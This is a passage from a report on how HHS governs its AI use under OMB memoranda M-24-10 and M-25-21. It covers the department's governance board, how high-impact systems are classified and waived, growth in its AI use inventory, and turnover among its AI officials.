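| Main work | Set priorities, oversee the strategy and, in the 2022 draft, vote on recommendations | Set priorities, guide policy and oversee the strategy |
| Power to approve or stop an AI system | None stated | None stated |

The Board's clearest advantage over the Council was its chair, the Deputy Secretary, who is the department's second-ranking official and could turn a recommendation into an instruction to the divisions. The Council's chair might have needed to ask the Secretary to issue one. HHS also could not let the Board lapse without breaking OMB's rules, which required it to exist and to meet.

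The two bodies differed less in their formal powers. HHS called the Board its "principal governance body" but described its work as "recommendations, advice, and monitoring". OMB had given the main powers over individual systems to the Chief AI Officer. In January 2025, eight months after the Board first met, the OCAIO still planned to document the "roles, responsibilities, and decision rights" of the department's governance bodies. At that point, the Board's authority over a division that disagreed with it probably depended mostly on Palm's own authority.

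President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ten days after HHS released the strategic plan, according to the Congressional Research Service. But OMB had also tied M-24-10 to two laws that remained in force, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act.

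## The arrangement under the 2025 rules and strategy

Three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), came out on 3 April 2025 and replaced M-24-10. In it, Russell Vought, the new OMB director, described the executive order's aims as American "global AI dominance" and responsible innovation.

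Vought told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. But he kept most of what OMB had set up in 2024, including the Chief AI Officers, the governance boards, the yearly inventory and a set of safeguards for the riskiest systems.

### What OMB changed

Large departments had 60 days to keep or name a Chief AI Officer and 90 days, until 2 July 2025, to convene a governance board. They could use an existing board, so HHS did not have to start again. Several of the detailed rules were different, though:

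| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the board | The Deputy Secretary, who could not delegate the role | Someone "at the Deputy Secretary level or equivalent" |
| Board meetings | At least twice a year | No minimum stated |
| AI that needs extra safeguards | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Who can decide that a system presumed to be in the category is not | The Chief AI Officer, who had to tell OMB within 30 days | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
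| Who can waive a safeguard | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

HHS still needs a Board under the 2025 rules, but OMB would find it harder to object if the Board rarely met.

The change in who classifies systems probably matters more in practice. A division can now conclude that its own system does not need the safeguards, as long as it documents the decision and notifies the Chief AI Officer. The officer can overrule the division at any time but must first notice the problem.

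### The Board and the senior division leaders

HHS responded with two documents dated 30 September 2025, the last day OMB allowed. Clark Minor, both CIO and acting Chief AI Officer, issued HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). Minor and Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill issued a new AI strategy. In the plan, Minor called the strategy "recently released", but the public may not have seen it until December, when Holland & Knight published a summary.

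In the strategy, HHS blamed "federated governance" for wasted resources and poor sharing between divisions. It had defended the federated model to OMB a decade earlier. The new approach, "OneHHS", was to give the divisions common tools, data and policies.

According to the compliance plan, O'Neill led the AI Governance Board, whose members were division leaders. The Board was to "oversee all major decisions related to AI", but HHS did not define "major". The Board was also to meet at least twice a year, although OMB no longer required this. In the strategy, HHS added that the Board would confer with the divisions more often if necessary, on matters such as cybersecurity and procurement.

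It is not entirely clear whether the Board's membership met OMB's rules, which still required boards to include representatives of functions such as cybersecurity, budget and civil rights. In its plan, HHS said the Board would "work closely with" senior officials in several of these areas, which could mean that they were members or only that the Board consulted them. Holland & Knight took them to be members.

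HHS also wrote in the plan that it "has established" a Board, without mentioning that the Board had first met in May 2024, as HHS (2024) had told OMB. The 2024 plan similarly left out the AI Council. Since HHS could leave out the history of a Board that was more than a year old, the Council's absence from the 2024 plan is weaker evidence that the Council and the Board were unconnected.

Alongside the Board, HHS had convened a group of senior division leaders to handle AI training, deployment and innovation. The Board and the acting Chief AI Officer were to consult them regularly about how the department governed, bought, developed and used AI. HHS did not name the group, list its members or set a meeting schedule.

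Holland & Knight calls this group the "AI Community of Practice", but neither HHS document does. The strategy's workforce chapter separately mentions "AI communities of practice" as a way for staff to share information, along with "AI champions" who coach their colleagues. The 2024 community was open to every employee, so its name would be odd for a group of senior leaders. The law firm may have learned the name from HHS, but it more likely combined two separate passages.

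The group's membership is closer to that of the 2021 Council. It could equally have grown out of the Senior Liaisons for AI, whom HHS does not mention in either document. No published evidence supports either connection.

In a passage of the strategy on assessing systems before deployment, HHS also credits "AI councils and AI governance" with faster sharing of information. The phrase is plural and in lower case, so it could refer to committees inside the divisions and does not show that the 2021 Council survived.

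### How a high-impact system reaches a decision

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the HHS division that runs the Office of Refugee Resettlement, plans to use computer vision to check the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children. The inventory labels the system high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Under the rules of OMB and the plan of HHS, it would go through roughly these steps:

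1. ACF decides whether the system is high-impact. The test is whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can meet the test even if a person oversees the decision.
2. ACF tests the system before launch, assesses its likely effects and prepares the other safeguards, which include staff training, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. An independent reviewer examines the case before an official accepts the risk.
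3. If ACF cannot meet a safeguard, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to waive it, pause the system until ACF fixes the problem, or halt the system entirely.
4. If the officer grants a waiver, the officer reports it to OMB within 30 days and reviews it every year. HHS publishes a summary with the reasons, as far as law and policy allow. The officer can revoke the waiver at any time.

Suppose ACF had the system ready but no way for a rejected sponsor to appeal. To waive that safeguard, the Chief AI Officer would have to find in writing that providing appeals would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Being behind schedule would not be enough on its own. Without a waiver, ACF would have to wait until it could offer appeals.

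ACF could also start with a pilot. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and, where possible, the people affected can opt out. The agency still has to apply the safeguards where practicable.

HHS gave the Board no specific role in any of these steps. The Board could set the general policy, and a waiver for a system as sensitive as ACF's might count as a "major" decision. A division that objected to a pause could presumably ask the Board to discuss it. But HHS did not say that the Board could overturn the Chief AI Officer's decision, or that the officer had to consult the Board first.

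The Deputy Secretary might be able to intervene anyway, as the Chief AI Officer's superior. OMB prohibits the officer from delegating waivers to subordinates, but the waiver rules do not address pressure from superiors.

HHS had not finished the procedure for waivers when it issued the plan. It expected to write one during fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which gave it until 30 September 2026, almost six months after the safeguards were due.

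### The number of AI uses

HHS listed 163 AI uses in its 2023 inventory and 271 in 2024. The 2024 inventory included 104 systems in operation and 16 that divisions had retired. Most of the others were still being developed or introduced.

In September 2025, HHS published two different forecasts of its AI use cases for that year. In the compliance plan, it said the number might "nearly double", which would have meant close to 542. In the strategy, it projected growth of about 70%, to roughly 461. The published count was 447, according to Government Executive (2026), an increase of 65%. No other agency reported more, although NASA came close with 425.

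AI use grew by 148% at the FDA, 87% at the CDC, 78% at CMS and 51% at NIH, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*.

FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found that more than half of the department's 2025 entries were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. HHS also left out the identification numbers that would let readers follow a system from one year to the next, so a renamed system can look new and it is hard to tell how many projects divisions started in 2025.

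Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop it was "not really clear" from the plan and strategy that HHS had prepared for so much growth. The criticism seems fair, because a Board that meets twice a year cannot examine 447 systems, and HHS put off much of the detailed work, including the waiver procedure and standard ways of collecting and classifying entries.

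### Why so few are high-impact

Only two of the 447 entries, less than 1%, were high-impact. The share was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop. HHS divisions had decided that another 13 systems were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presumed they were.

This could have innocent explanations. Many HHS systems handle paperwork or support research, and NASA, which also does a lot of research, reported only one high-impact use. But none of the four systems HHS had placed in the equivalent categories in 2024 was in the high-impact category a year later.

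One of the four was a Palantir system at ACF that extracts information from government notices about children separated from their parents. ACF argued that the system only pulls out key data points and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. This is plausible, because staff use the results to find missing information and ask for it. Anex-Ries pointed out there was little room for error with such vulnerable children, and doubted that HHS was reading the definition faithfully.

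Another ACF system sorted reports about the safety of children who had left the agency's care. According to its 2024 entry, it would recommend which reports staff should handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 listed only extracting data and checking that forms were complete. The lower classification makes sense if ACF dropped the recommendations, but if it changed only the description, the system's ranking could still delay a child's case.

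The least convincing case is at HRSA, which planned to have generative AI read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring" but did not list the system even as presumed high-impact. The system was not yet in use, but a first score could easily influence who gets a scholarship.

A single Board meeting could cover the two high-impact systems and the 13 that divisions ruled out. HHS does not appear to have said whether the Board has reviewed any of them.

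### The deadline of 3 April 2026

In its plan, HHS promised that divisions would apply the safeguards to high-impact systems by 3 April 2026 or stop using those systems until they complied. It is unclear whether the divisions did so. When FedScoop published *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* later that month, HHS had not answered questions or posted an updated inventory. Other agencies had added details of their safeguards, reclassified systems or withdrawn them. In June, HHS's inventory page still listed 29 January as its last review date.

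HHS may have had little to do by the deadline, because both of its high-impact systems were listed in the inventory as not yet deployed. The ACF identity check seems to fit that description. The other system, a CMS identity-checking tool called iVeri-Fi, is harder to classify. FedScoop reported that, according to its inventory entry, a contractor had begun using the tool in 2024 and it was already part of a system for eligibility workers. If so, CMS needed to have the safeguards ready, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool.

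### Who has held the key posts

HHS reportedly appointed Peter Bowman-Davis as Chief AI Officer after the change of administration. His dates in the post are unclear, and neither of the September 2025 documents mentions him. By then Minor was acting Chief AI Officer as well as CIO. OMB allowed a CIO to hold both posts if the CIO had significant expertise in AI.

Minor was still acting in February 2026, when six of the eight top officials in the CIO's office held at least one acting role, according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* (2026).

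HHS then formalized the link between the two posts. In its *Statement of Organization, Functions, and Delegations of Authority* (2026), published on the day of the safeguards deadline, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. placed the Chief AI Officer directly under the CIO. He also moved the CIO's office out of the administration division and had it report to him and the Deputy Secretary. While Minor held both posts, he in effect supervised himself. The notice makes the OCAIO responsible for AI strategy, governance and guidance, but does not mention the Board.

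By 28 July 2026 Minor was no longer on the department's list of technology leaders. HHS's *OCIO Leadership* (2026) listed David Hong as acting CIO and Arman Sharma as deputy Chief AI Officer, in charge of carrying out the AI strategy. It marked the Chief Technology Officer's post as vacant but did not list a Chief AI Officer. Hong or someone else may have held that title without the page showing it, and it is unclear who holds it now. If the post was vacant then, it is unclear who could have signed a waiver, because OMB does not let the Chief AI Officer delegate that responsibility to a deputy.

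The Board also lost its chair, Deputy Secretary O'Neill, seven weeks before the safeguards deadline. The Senate had confirmed him in June 2025, and he left on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Acting CDC director, a top deputy to RFK Jr. at HHS, leaves* (2026). Trump had not named a successor when BioSpace's *CDC Left Leaderless Again After Acting Director Departs HHS* (2026) appeared a few days later.

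Around the same time, HHS made Chris Klomp chief counsellor, overseeing all of the department's operations, according to pharmaphorum's *Report says Jim O'Neill's time at HHS is nearing its end*. OMB's 2025 rules might allow Klomp to chair the Board as the equivalent of a Deputy Secretary, but HHS does not appear to have said who has chaired it since O'Neill left.

### Whether the two bodies still meet

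No published record shows that the Board met in 2026. The 2025 documents describe how often the Board should meet but give no dates for meetings under O'Neill. This is fairly weak evidence that the Board stopped meeting, since HHS published so little about its earlier work. The departure of its chair is a better reason to doubt that the Board still meets, although another senior official could have taken over without an announcement.

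The evidence on the Community is also weak. The web page for the 2024 community was still online in June 2026, but HHS described the OCAIO there as part of ASTP/ONC, more than two months after moving it to the CIO's office. Someone may have forgotten to update the page. The page also does not show whether any of the work groups meet. Neither the Board nor the Community appears on the department's main AI page, which HHS last reviewed in December 2025.

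The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits HHS independently, may be able to find out more. On 2 July 2026 it announced project OAS-26-18-012, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which will examine whether HHS has set up governance for developing and using AI that follows federal and departmental requirements. The project page listed no report that month. OIG did not name the Board, but the auditors could hardly assess AI governance at HHS without asking whether the Board meets, and they can request minutes that HHS has not made public.
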